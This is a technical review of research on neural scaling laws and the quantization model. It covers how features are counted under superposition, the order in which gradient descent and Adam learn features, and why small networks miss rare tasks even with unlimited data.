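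Steady gains of 16 points need not conflict with a tenfold growth in facts, because the score is the share of a chosen set of questions that a model answers, and the choice of questions largely determines the slope. Li used six reference models to sort questions into tiers, placing each question in the tier of the smallest model that answers it. The reference models with 0.5 billion and 1 trillion parameters are four tiers apart. Four tiers are worth 57 points, so the tier design alone implies a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If frequencies follow a power law, the number of facts in each successive tier could still grow enormously.

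The order of the tiers also depends partly on how the questions were selected. Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller reference model answered and a larger one missed, judging them probably ambiguous, but some may have been real exceptions to the order. The stronger result is that models from 19 developers, most of which were not used to sort the questions, lie close to one line.

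Li also looked for a trend over time in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been 1.29 points a month if facts had followed the trend reported for reasoning benchmarks, where models half the size match earlier results after about 3.5 months. The number of parameters needed to store facts thus seems to have stayed roughly constant, while the number needed for skills fell. This means a ranking of features by contribution per parameter can change as training methods improve, even if the text stays the same.

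### When both parameters and data are limited

A larger model has room for more features, but it learns them only if the text contains enough examples of them. Let n_N be the number of quanta that a given network could learn from unlimited data, and n_D the number that a network of unlimited size could learn from a given dataset. In the simplest version of the quantization model, the network learns the smaller of the two numbers. Adding parameters therefore lowers the loss only if n_N is smaller than n_D; otherwise the network needs more data.

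Experiments with repeated data contradict this rule. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports results for 20 combinations of model size and dataset, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and from 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The models went through their data many times, and the researchers tuned the training settings for each combination. With 100 million tokens, the loss fell at every increase in size, from 3.62 nats for the smallest model to 3.34 for the largest. More text lowered the loss of every model, and the benefit grew with model size, contrary to the additive formula. According to the best-fitting curve, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest.

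The paper uses a softer rule to combine the two limits:

1/n = 1/n_N + 1/n_D

Suppose a network could learn 100,000 quanta if only its capacity limited it, and also 100,000 if only its data did. With both limits, it learns 50,000. With ten times the parameters and the same text, it learns about 91,000, or 1.8 times as many. Learning ten times as many also requires 12 times as much data if α is 0.083, or 22 times as much if α is 0.34.

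Since n_N is proportional to N and n_D to D^(1/(1+α)), where D is the number of distinct tokens, substituting n into the loss formula gives the quanta-based joint law:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N + B / D^(1/(1+α)))^α

A variant called SoftQ adds a constant, ρ, that sets how sharply one limit takes over from the other:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^ρ + B / D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

It reduces to the quanta-based law at ρ = 1 and approaches the minimum rule as ρ grows. The comparison below also includes a 2023 law by Muennighoff and colleagues, which discounts repeated tokens and excess parameters. Errors are root-mean-square differences in loss. For the held-out test, the researchers fitted each law to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the loss of the five runs with 400 million.

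| Law | Fitted constants | Error, all 20 runs | Error, held-out runs | Error, another team's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (Chinchilla) | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta-based | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta-based law has the fewest constants but outperforms both older laws, and SoftQ does better still. This is good evidence that the value of data depends on model size, but weaker evidence for the quanta themselves. SoftQ has the same form as the formula Videau and colleagues fitted, except that it ties the data exponent to the parameter exponent, as the quantization model requires. The two older laws have separately fitted exponents, but they also differ from SoftQ in form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tying the exponents.

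The fitted constants also differ widely between sets of runs. On the paper's runs, SoftQ gives α = 0.14, ρ = 0.80 and a floor of 0.31 nats. On the other team's runs, which used text from the same web collection, it gives 0.59, 1.45 and 2.44 nats. A law can predict losses well without determining how common the quanta are or how sharply the limits combine.

If the first set of constants is taken at face value, a roughly tenfold increase in parameters, from 141 million to 1.44 billion, would add few quanta when text is scarce. Their number would grow by a factor of only 1.4 with 100 million tokens and 2 with 400 million. Even this gain requires suitable training. When the models made a single pass over 100 million tokens, the largest had a higher loss than the smallest, 5.30 nats against 4.87.

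### Missing features can hide in the floor

All these estimates infer n from the loss, assuming that the network has learned the quanta at the top of the list. Eric Michaud considered the case where networks of every size miss every M-th quantum, which leaves the scaling exponent unchanged.

The missing quanta have ranks M, 2M, 3M and so on. Their frequencies add up to exactly M^−(α+1), whatever the size of the network. If the network has learned all the other quanta up to rank n, its loss is

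L_n ≈ L_∞ + (b − a) M^−(α+1) + (1 − 1/M) C n^−α

The middle term is constant, so fitting the curve includes it in the floor. The last term has the usual exponent and a slightly smaller coefficient. With M = 10 and α = 0.083, the missing quanta would have helped on 8% of tokens. With M = 2, networks would miss half of all quanta, which affect 47% of tokens, but the curve above the floor would have the same slope.

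We therefore can't infer from a smooth loss curve which features a model lacks, or even that the missing ones are rare. The loss floor fitted to the curve may include loss from common features that networks of this kind never learn.

### If features share room

Counting quanta as present or absent assumes that the network represents each one separately. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, which makes them interfere with each other. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that larger language models improve mainly because this interference shrinks.

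Liu and colleagues studied a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. Feature k is active in a fraction p_k of examples. The network gives each feature a vector of m numbers, where m is the width, and adds up the vectors of the active features. It then estimates how strongly each feature was active from the overlap between this sum and that feature's vector. They controlled superposition with a training term that either shrank the vectors, so that rare features lost their representation, or kept every vector's length close to 1.

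With weak superposition, a network of width m represents roughly the m most common features. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it leaves out, as in the quantization model, except that width replaces the number of quanta. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. Actual losses were slightly higher than predicted because the networks did not represent exactly the most common features.

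With strong superposition, every feature has a vector, and the loss comes from interference between these vectors. If only feature j is active, the network also detects a little of feature i, in proportion to the overlap between their vectors. Only m vectors can be at right angles to each other in m dimensions. When there are many more, the largest overlap between two vectors of length 1 cannot be much smaller than 1/√m, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions. The error is the square of the overlap, or about 1/m, so doubling the network's width, m, halves the loss.

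This result doesn't require a power law in the data. Liu and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as 1/m when feature frequencies declined exponentially, linearly, or as a moderately steep power law. Frequency still affects how well the network represents a feature. The most common features get longer vectors that overlap little, while those of rarer features overlap more.

Steep power laws are an exception. Only about m²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps near 1/√m, and the remaining features have more interference. If frequencies fall as k^−s, with s equal to α + 1 in the quantization model, the combined frequency of these remaining features falls as m^−2(s−1). In the experiments, the loss exponent was close to 1 or 2(s − 1), whichever was larger, so the frequencies began to matter when s exceeded about 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive it. The values of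 α considered so far for language, 0.083 and about 0.35, would put s below 1.5.

In real language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the matrix that holds one output vector per token. Across the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to model width. They also fitted the part of the loss that depends on model size and found that it fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

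The exponent is weaker evidence than the overlaps. In the Chinchilla models, parameters grew as about m^2.52, so a parameter exponent of 0.35 gives a width exponent of 0.88, which Liu and colleagues count as agreement. But a quantization model with α = 0.35 gives the same 0.88. Wider models are usually also deeper, and the small network has no layers that process text, so some of the improvement may come from depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict that part of the loss.

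### What a count can mean under superposition

If every feature has at least a faint representation, the number a model has learned depends on how accurately a feature must be readable to count. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition this way, by specifying an error tolerance and a class of decoders, the procedures that read features back.

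Two rarely active features can share a dimension if one points in the positive direction and the other in the negative. Because they seldom occur together, a decoder can recover one almost perfectly by keeping only the positive part, and the other by keeping only the negative part. A linear decoder can explain at most half of each feature's variance. The dimension therefore counts as holding two features if nonlinear decoding is allowed, but none under a strict linear standard.

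One possible count, from the small network of Liu and colleagues, is the number of features whose vectors are longer than 1. This number grew roughly as m²/2, where m is the network's width, until it included every feature. Under the Chinchilla relation between width and parameters, a tenfold increase in parameters would give about six times as many such features. For single tokens, this growth would already have ended, because a width of about 320 is enough for a vocabulary of 50,000. Nobody knows how many features more abstract than tokens there are to represent.

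Shi and colleagues describe families of logical tasks for which a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. A count of readable features can therefore overstate how many tasks a network can perform.

For facts, the older picture, in which a feature is either present or absent, holds up better. Gu and colleagues found a sharp transition with model size in both recall of biographies and the loss on them. If small models stored every biography faintly, the loss should have improved gradually.

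## Why would gradient descent find the largest contributors first?

The quantization model's conjecture about learning order combines two claims. The first is that the best network of limited size ends up with the features that reduce loss the most. The second is that gradient descent learns those features before the others.

The claim about which features a network has at the end of training and the claim about the order in which it learns them don't imply each other. A network with room for every feature could learn them all in any order. If a network learns the largest contributors first, it could still use too much room on them and miss others that would have fitted. The knapsack argument supports only the claim about the end of training. The claim about order needs an account of how fast gradient descent learns each feature.

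### The basic argument

Michaud and colleagues assume that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k because a rarer feature contributes less to the average gradient. A feature that is 100 times rarer contributes 100 times less, so it should take 100 times as many steps to learn.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work through the simplest case. Give each feature its own parameter, w_k, which measures how far the network is from having learned it, and let the loss be the sum of ½ p_k w_k² over all features. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w_k by (1 − η p_k), so after t steps

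w_k(t) = (1 − η p_k)^t w_k(0) ≈ e^(−η p_k t) w_k(0)

The remaining distance halves about every 0.69/(η p_k) steps. A higher learning rate would speed up the rare features, but the same rate applies to every feature. If the rate exceeds 1/p_1, the updates to the most common feature overshoot, and above 2/p_1 they diverge.

In this example, learning time depends on frequency, not on loss contribution. A feature with a larger starting distance w_k(0) contributes more to the loss and has a larger gradient, but it has further to go. The two effects cancel, so it takes just as long to cover any given fraction of the distance. Contribution affects learning time only if larger features also grow proportionally faster, which happens in networks with more than one layer.

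### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analyzed a network that multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by another. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but using two layers changes how the network learns. The task breaks into modes, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. A mode's strength, s, measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the training data.

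The network represents a mode with one number in each layer, a and b, and has learned it when ab = s. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u (s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each layer's update is proportional to the weight in the other layer, so growth is very slow while both are small. It then speeds up and levels off as u approaches s. The result is a long plateau followed by a rapid rise, even though nothing in the task is discrete. The time to go from a small value ε to within ε of s is

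t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Ignoring the logarithm, a mode twice as strong takes half as long to learn. Learning a mode of strength s lowers the squared error by an amount proportional to s², so this network learns modes in order of their contribution to the loss, largest first. Because contribution grows with s² but learning time shrinks only in proportion to 1/s, a mode that contributes 100 times as much takes about a tenth as long to learn.

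A linear network with only N hidden units also ends training with the N strongest modes, though for a separate reason. The gradient is zero wherever the network has learned any N of the modes, so training could in principle stall with the wrong set, but every such point is unstable except the one with the N strongest.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that keep the modes from interacting. When Saxe and colleagues simulated networks with small random starting weights, the curves were close to the predicted ones. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly, but they expected this to depend on the task.

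### Kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input by comparing that input with the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel. An extremely wide neural network with suitable starting weights learns in the same way. The kernel splits any target function into components, each with an eigenvalue λ. During gradient descent on a fixed training set, the error in a component shrinks with training time t as e^(−λt), so the time needed to learn it is proportional to 1/λ.

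Eigenvalues also determine which components need the least data. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the learnability of a component as the average fraction of it that the method recovers from n examples. They estimate it as

learnability = λ / (λ + κ)

where κ is the same for all components and falls as n grows. Components with λ far above κ are learned almost fully, and those far below it hardly at all. Simon and colleagues also prove that the learnabilities of a complete set of components can never add up to more than n. The components therefore compete: raising one eigenvalue can only lower the learnability of the others.

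Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived the resulting learning curves in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020). Each additional example removes a larger percentage of the error in components with larger eigenvalues. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the model learns smooth components first and needs on the order of d^k examples to learn those of degree k. The theory closely matched the errors of trained networks of finite width. One four-layer network needed more than 200 examples to learn degree-2 components and did not learn degree-4 components in the range tested.

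These results support a fixed order of learning, but not one set by contribution to loss. The network's architecture and the input distribution determine the eigenvalues. In the formula that Bordelon and colleagues derive, the target function affects only the overall size of each component's error. A component could therefore account for nearly all of the loss and still be among the last learned.

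For example, a parity task is to determine whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. There are 4,960 ways to choose 3 bits out of 32, and a kernel that treats all bits alike has the same learnability for each of these parities. By the law that Simon and colleagues proved, this learnability is at most n/4,960, where n is the number of training examples. With 800 examples it is at most 16%, so at least 70% of the squared error remains, even if the parity is the entire task.

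Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a simple language model that predicts each word from the previous word alone, using a table with one row per word. The eigenvalue for the row of the k-th most common word is that word's frequency, p_k, so gradient descent learns the row in a time proportional to 1/p_k. When p_k falls as k^−(α+1), the loss falls with the same exponent, α/(α+1), that the quantization model predicts for training steps.

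None of these settings requires the model to discover features. The kernel is fixed before training, the table already has a row for each word, and a linear network can only reweight and add its inputs. A language model has to build features that its inputs do not supply directly, such as a procedure for adding numbers. The derivations also assume plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with Adam or a related optimizer. Adam rescales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients, which weakens the link between how often a feature appears and how fast it is learned.

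### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues designed a problem in which a network must discover its features and the experimenter controls how common each one is. Each input has 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, and exactly one of them is 1. Its position identifies which of 500 tasks applies. The other 100 are random task bits. The answer is the parity of 3 particular task bits, which differ from task to task. Knowing only one or two of the three gives no information about the answer.

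The frequency of task i was proportional to i^−1.4, which corresponds to α = 0.4. The most common task made up about 35% of examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Every input belonged to a single task, and solving any task reduced the loss by 1 bit on each of its examples. Ranking the tasks by frequency therefore gives the same order as ranking them by loss contribution, so the experiment cannot show which of the two determines when a task is learned.

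The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The researchers trained them with Adam for 200,000 steps, using 20,000 fresh examples per step. To study the effect of data separately, they also trained a sufficiently wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

The loss on each task plateaued, then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. With more steps, more data or more neurons, the networks learned more tasks, roughly from most to least frequent. The order was noisiest when network size varied, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which tasks a network learned.

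The learning speeds did not match the theory. The time for a task's loss to fall below 0.1 bits grew only as p_k^−0.81, so a task 100 times rarer took about 42 times as long. The exponent for training steps, α_S, was about 0.45, while the predicted value was 0.29.

Faster learning of rare tasks explains only part of this gap. Putting p_k^−0.81 into the quantization model raises the predicted α_S to about 0.35. The finite number of tasks probably contributes too. After the first 100 tasks, the remaining 400 account for about 6% of examples, whereas an infinite list with the same power law would still have 13% left. The loss therefore falls more steeply as the network approaches the end of the list.

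The researchers repeated the experiment for other values of α. The exponent for parameters, α_N, should equal α, but it was lower when α was small and higher when α was large. They suggested that a network's size may affect both how well it trains and how much it can hold.

The exponent for data was well above the prediction when α was small, apparently because of overfitting. The researchers recorded each network at its lowest test loss, before it had learned some of the rarer tasks. When they also counted tasks learned later in the run, the number of tasks learned grew with the amount of data roughly as predicted.

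### A solvable version of the task

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, connected this experiment to the theory of linear networks. Their model has the correct parity function for each task built in, and it only has to learn how strongly to use each one. It represents this strength as a product of two parameters, like a mode in a two-layer linear network. If S is the strength required and R_k the strength reached for task k, then

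R_k(t) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) e^(−2η p_k S t))

This is again an S-shaped curve. Frequency only multiplies time, so a task that is ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly.

A real network must also discover the parity functions. Nam and colleagues represented this as a constant slowdown, which they measured on a network trained on one task. That network was 22 times slower than the model. With this adjustment, the model predicted fairly accurately when a network with 1,000 hidden neurons would begin to learn each of five tasks. The network was trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of data at each step. In a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, the time at which each of five tasks emerged was also proportional to 1/p_k.

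They calibrated the effects of data and size in the same way. To learn a task with 3 relevant bits out of 32, a network needed about 800 examples and about 4 hidden neurons per task. By the limit derived above, a kernel that treats all bits alike would still have at least 70% of its error after 800 examples. Trained networks can therefore depart from a kernel's fixed learning order, because they build features suited to the task.

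Real networks also followed frequency less strictly than the model. When the number of neurons was limited, they usually learned the more common tasks, but in a few runs they learned a rarer task instead of a more common one. Nam and colleagues suspect that the starting weights happened to favor the rarer task. These exceptions matter for the claim about the end of training because the networks in those runs finished with a set of tasks that was not the best available.

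Nam and colleagues required the same strength, S, for every task. If the strengths differ, the same equation gives an order that follows neither frequency nor contribution. The speed of learning is proportional to p_k S_k, and the contribution to the squared error is proportional to p_k S_k²:

| Task | Frequency | Required strength | Relative speed | Relative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
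| B | 4% | 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The model learns task A first, although task B contributes more to the loss.

### The domino effect

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas it should have taken ten times as long if the network learned each task independently at a speed proportional to its frequency. Rapid progress on the rarer task began just as the common task was finishing, a pattern they call the domino effect.

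To explain it, they studied a model with 1,000 parameters in which learning a task means moving a certain distance in a certain direction. These directions are at right angles, so under SGD the tasks do not affect one another, and the rarer task's learning time grows roughly as 1/p_k. They compared this with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every parameter by the same fixed amount, up or down depending on the gradient's sign. Under sign descent, the rarer task took at most about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was. Adam fell between SGD and sign descent.

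The delay arises because both tasks depend on the same parameters. While the common task's gradient is much larger, it determines the sign of the total gradient for almost every parameter, so the updates barely help the rare task. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient vanishes and the rare task's small gradient determines the signs. The size of sign descent's updates doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so the network then learns the rare task at full speed.

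Liu and colleagues summarize this competition in an equation for u_i, the fraction of task i that the network has yet to learn:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N_0)

Here η is an effective learning rate and N_0 represents updates wasted on noise. If N_0 is zero, the sum of u_i over all tasks falls at the constant rate η. The number of tasks learned, n, then grows in proportion to the number of steps, S, whereas in the quantization model it grows as S^(1/(α+1)).

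The equation also implies that u_i = C^(p_i), where C is the same for all tasks and falls from 1 toward 0. Plain gradient descent gives the same relation, with C = e^(−2ηt). When the common task is half learned, for example, the rare task's progress is the same under both rules. Both rules therefore finish the tasks in the same order, from most to least frequent. Only the timing differs, because the denominator shrinks as the network completes the common tasks, which speeds up the rest.

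Tasks are learned strictly one after another only if each is much more common than the next. In the simulations, this happened only for steep power laws and the first few tasks. Otherwise the learning curves overlapped. Features far down a realistic frequency ranking are nearly as common as their neighbors, so a network would probably learn many of them together.

If n grows in proportion to S, then α_S equals α, and for α = 0.4 the prediction rises from 0.29 to 0.40, closer to the 0.45 that Michaud and colleagues measured. Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-task parity experiment with four settings of Adam. With the settings that performed best, α_S tended to fall between the two predictions. The settings also changed α_N, so even the exponent for network size depends partly on the optimizer.

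Equal exponents for parameters and steps would also be consistent with the Chinchilla refit. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their model fully describes how language models scale.

### Rare words and the choice of optimizer

The optimizer has a large effect on how language models learn rare words. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and grouped the target tokens by frequency, with each group covering about 10% of the text. SGD barely reduced the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced it on every group.

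They found the same pattern in images. They started with a standard set of handwritten digits, which has 10 classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 artificial classes of 5 images each, so that half of the images belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. They used the whole dataset at every step, so rare classes missing from some batches cannot explain the failure.

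Kunstner and colleagues proved how class frequency affects gradient descent and sign descent in an idealized case where all examples of a class are identical and different classes share no inputs. Under gradient descent, the loss on class k eventually falls as 1/(p_k t), where p_k is the class's frequency and t is training time, so a class that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on frequency, because frequency scales the gradient without changing its sign.

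This seems to contradict the domino effect, where sign descent learned tasks in order of frequency. An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the order depends on whether the tasks share parameters. They used a loss with four parts, each with a tenth of the weight of the one before. When each part depended on its own parameter, sign descent reduced all four at the same pace. When every parameter affected all four parts, they fell one after another, starting with the part with the largest weight.

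Sign descent therefore learns features in order of frequency only when they share parameters. Adam behaves less simply, but whether features share parameters should still matter. In a language model, each token has its own row of weights in the output layer, so a model trained with Adam can raise the probability of a rare token before it has learned the common ones. Features in the middle layers share their parameters with many others, so those with larger gradients may still be learned first. Kunstner and colleagues measured rarity only by the frequency of the token to be predicted. They suggest that rare rules and facts may cause similar difficulties, but they did not test this.

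How much sign descent helps also depends on the distribution of frequencies. For words that follow Zipf's law, Kunstner and Bach calculated that making the vocabulary 100 times as large means gradient descent needs about 63 times as many steps to remove 90% of the reducible loss, while sign descent needs only 10 times as many. Their predictions closely matched runs on web text. If frequencies fall more steeply than Zipf's law, gradient descent needs fewer steps than sign descent once the vocabulary is large enough, because its number of steps stops growing.

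Whatever the optimizer, a network needs to see enough examples of a feature before it can learn it. If it needs 1,000 examples and the feature helps on one token in 4 million, the network must first process about 4 billion tokens. If the feature helps on one token in 40 million, it must process about 40 billion. In training that passes over the text once, this minimum time is proportional to 1/p_k. It did not matter much in the parity experiments, where even the rarest task appeared about once in every batch. For the rarest features of natural text, it could be the main limit, and the network would then tend to learn frequent features before rare ones that contribute more to the loss.

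## Why do small models miss rare tasks even with unlimited data?

Huang and colleagues argue that a small model cannot learn everything a large one knows just by training on more text. In their account, rare tasks compete with common ones for the network's capacity, and more text does not help the rare ones because it adds examples of both.

### A gap that more data cannot close

The first argument uses only the scaling law for the loss. It compares a large model trained on the amount of text that makes the best use of its computing budget with a small model trained on unlimited text. If the small model can reach the large model's loss, more data can make up for its smaller size. Otherwise, part of the large model's advantage comes from size alone.

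Huang and colleagues infer that size alone accounts for part of why small models miss rare tasks, because loss falls faster with size when data is unlimited (an exponent of 0.46) than when the computing budget is split optimally between model size and data (0.34). The 0.46 looks like a mistake. Both Chinchilla fits put the loss exponent for parameters near 0.34 or 0.35, and 0.46 is close to another exponent in the original fit, which describes how fast the best model size grows with the computing budget. In the additive formula, loss also falls with size at the same exponent in both cases.

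The conclusion survives for another reason. If the cost of training is proportional to parameters times tokens, the best split of a budget makes the data term α/β times as large as the parameter term. The reducible loss of a large model with N_l parameters is then (1 + α/β) A / N_l^α. With unlimited data, the reducible loss of a small model with N_s parameters is A / N_s^α. The small model can never catch up if

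(N_l / N_s)^α > 1 + α/β

With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a small model can't match a large one with any amount of text if the large one has more than about 7 times as many parameters. Below that ratio, the small model can match it, but the text it needs rises steeply as the size gap grows. A model half the size of the large one needs 2.5 times as much text, and a model a fifth of the size needs about 70 times as much. With the original Chinchilla exponents, the limit is a ratio of about 10.

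These figures extend a fitted curve to infinite data, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may not hold that far.

### Which features a network of width N keeps

Huang and colleagues used their mixture of regression tasks to find out which features a small model lacks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers. Every task has its own block of positions in the list, and the network must output the numbers in that block, each multiplied by a fixed factor. An encoder shared by all tasks compresses the whole input into N numbers, where N is the width of the network, and a separate decoder for each task reconstructs the answer from them. The encoder and decoders are all linear.

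A feature here is one direction in the input that matters for one task. Its strength, λ, is the network's squared error on the task's examples when the encoder drops the feature. If the task makes up a fraction p of all examples, dropping the feature adds p × λ to the mean loss. This product is the feature's utility, and the network's loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it drops. An encoder with room for N directions therefore does best when it keeps the N features with the highest utility. Huang and colleagues prove that keeping blends of several features does no better.

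In this setting, a feature's utility is its loss contribution. Every feature also uses the same amount of capacity, one unit of width, so ranking features by contribution gives the same order as ranking them by contribution per unit of capacity.

Suppose there are two tasks, with frequencies of 0.85 and 0.15, and the strength of the j-th feature of each is 1/j². The common task's features have utilities of 0.85, 0.213, 0.094 and so on, and the rare task's have 0.15, 0.038, 0.017 and so on. Merging the two lists gives the order in which features enter as the network gets wider:

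| Width | Feature added | Its utility | Error left on the common task | Error left on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.850 | 39% | 100% |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.213 | 24% | 100% |
| 3 | Rare task, first | 0.150 | 24% | 39% |
| 4 | Common task, third | 0.094 | 17% | 39% |
| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.053 | 13% | 39% |
| 6 | Rare task, second | 0.038 | 13% | 24% |

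A network of width 2 that fully minimizes its loss makes no progress on the rare task, however much data it trains on. Yet a network of width 1 could learn the rare task's first feature if it trained only on that task. The network of width 2 would also learn this feature if the rare task made up slightly more than 20% of the examples, because the feature would then have a higher utility than the common task's second feature.

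In the simplest experiment, each of 32 tasks had a single feature, so a network should need a width of k to learn the k-th most common task. Huang and colleagues trained networks of 17 widths, from 1 to 64, and the results matched this prediction as closely as the spacing between widths allowed. In the main experiments, each task had many features and the networks trained for 100,000 steps. Extending training to a million steps at six of the widths made no difference. The error on tasks beyond a network's predicted capacity stayed close to that of a constant guess.

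The researchers then separated utility from frequency by making rarer tasks more complex. A complex task spreads its signal over more features, whose strengths decline more slowly. Two features covered 90% of the signal in the most common task, compared with 12 in the rarest. Frequency alone no longer predicted what the networks learned, but utility still predicted the loss on each task well. For example, the networks prioritized the rarest task's third feature over later features of some more common tasks. This is good evidence for ranking features by contribution instead of frequency, although it comes from a network in which all features take up equal room.

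The theorem describes the best network after training is finished. Huang and colleagues expect training to add features in the same order, as happens in the deep linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analyzed. The limit of N features is strict because every feature in the theorem's setting is active in every example, so a linear encoder gains nothing from superposition. In text, most features are inactive most of the time, so superposition lets a network represent more than N.

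### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

Gradient descent processes one batch at a time, and a rare task may be missing from most batches. Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a single neuron and two tasks. An angle θ describes what the neuron represents: at 0° it serves only the common task, and at 90° only the rare one. A training step on the rare task increases θ by about η sin 2θ, where η is the learning rate, and a step on the common task reduces it by the same amount. If G steps on the common task follow one step on the rare task, a small angle θ_0 shrinks to

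θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G θ_0 ≈ e^(−2ηG) θ_0

With a learning rate of 0.01, only about 13% of the angle remains after 100 steps on the common task, so the neuron has to start almost from the beginning when the next rare example arrives. In a simulation where the common task made up 90% of examples, a network with one neuron learned only the common task, while a network with two neurons learned both, using one for each.

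In a wider network, the strength of the common tasks' pull is limited by how much they still have to learn. Let δ be the residual, the total utility of the common-task features that the encoder still lacks, and let μ_1 be the highest utility of any common-task feature. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient from the common tasks is at most

2 √(μ_1 δ)

Cutting the residual to a hundredth therefore cuts this limit to a tenth. Once a wide network has learned almost everything the common tasks require, their gradient fades and no longer disturbs the remaining width. A narrow network never reaches that point because it doesn't have enough room. But the formula is only an upper bound, so a large residual allows strong updates without guaranteeing them.

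Whether a network keeps a rare feature also depends on the utility of the common feature it would displace. In the two-task example, the common task's second feature has a utility of 0.213, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.150. If a network of width 2 turned its encoder by an angle θ from the common feature toward the rare one, the mean loss would rise by about 0.063 sin²θ, so further training would turn it back. At width 3, the weakest common feature in place has a utility of only 0.094, so the rare feature displaces it and remains.

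Huang and colleagues checked the role of the residual in trained networks. They defined the common tasks as the smallest set that made up at least 80% of the examples. When the residual for these tasks was above the predicted threshold, the encoder captured no more of the rarest task than a random encoder would. Below the threshold, the captured share rose steeply. This pattern held for four distributions of task frequency, and the threshold shifted between them as predicted.

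### The same frequency with longer gaps

These results do not yet show that forgetting matters, since a small network might miss rare tasks simply because it does best by using its capacity for other features. To isolate the effect of forgetting, Huang and colleagues changed the spacing of the rare examples while keeping their overall frequency fixed. They withheld the rarest task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then put all the withheld examples into one batch. The task made up about 0.06% of examples and a batch held 512, so after the longest gap nearly 400 of them were from the rare task.

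The network learned less of the rare task as the gap between injections grew, even though the task's frequency and utility stayed the same. If only the best use of capacity mattered, the gap would have no effect. The effect was much larger in narrow networks. During training, a narrow network learned some of the rare task at each injection and lost nearly all of it before the next, while a wide network kept part of what it had learned each time and built on it.

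The training program limited how far any single batch could move the parameters, which weakens the comparison. It clipped large gradients and used a version of Adam, which rescales updates. The network may therefore learn less from 400 rare examples in one batch than from the same examples spread over 1,280 steps, even if it forgets nothing. The losses recorded between injections are more direct evidence of forgetting than the results at the end of training.

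### Injecting rare tasks into a language model's training text

Huang and colleagues then repeated the tests with OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained models of five sizes, labeled 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two artificial tasks that a model would not otherwise encounter.

Both tasks use 100 random tokens from the vocabulary, each standing for a hidden number from 0 to 99. An example consists of two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two label words, depending on whether the first number is smaller than the second. In modular addition, the answer is the token for the sum of the two numbers, starting again from 0 after 99, so 70 plus 50 gives 20. There are 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them. To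 answer correctly on the other half, a model has to infer the hidden numbers or their order rather than just memorize the training pairs.

The frequencies of the inserted examples ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. For the comparison task, a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means one example per batch of 4.2 million tokens. Over a full run of about 50,000 batches, each training pair would appear about ten times at that frequency and about once at the lowest.

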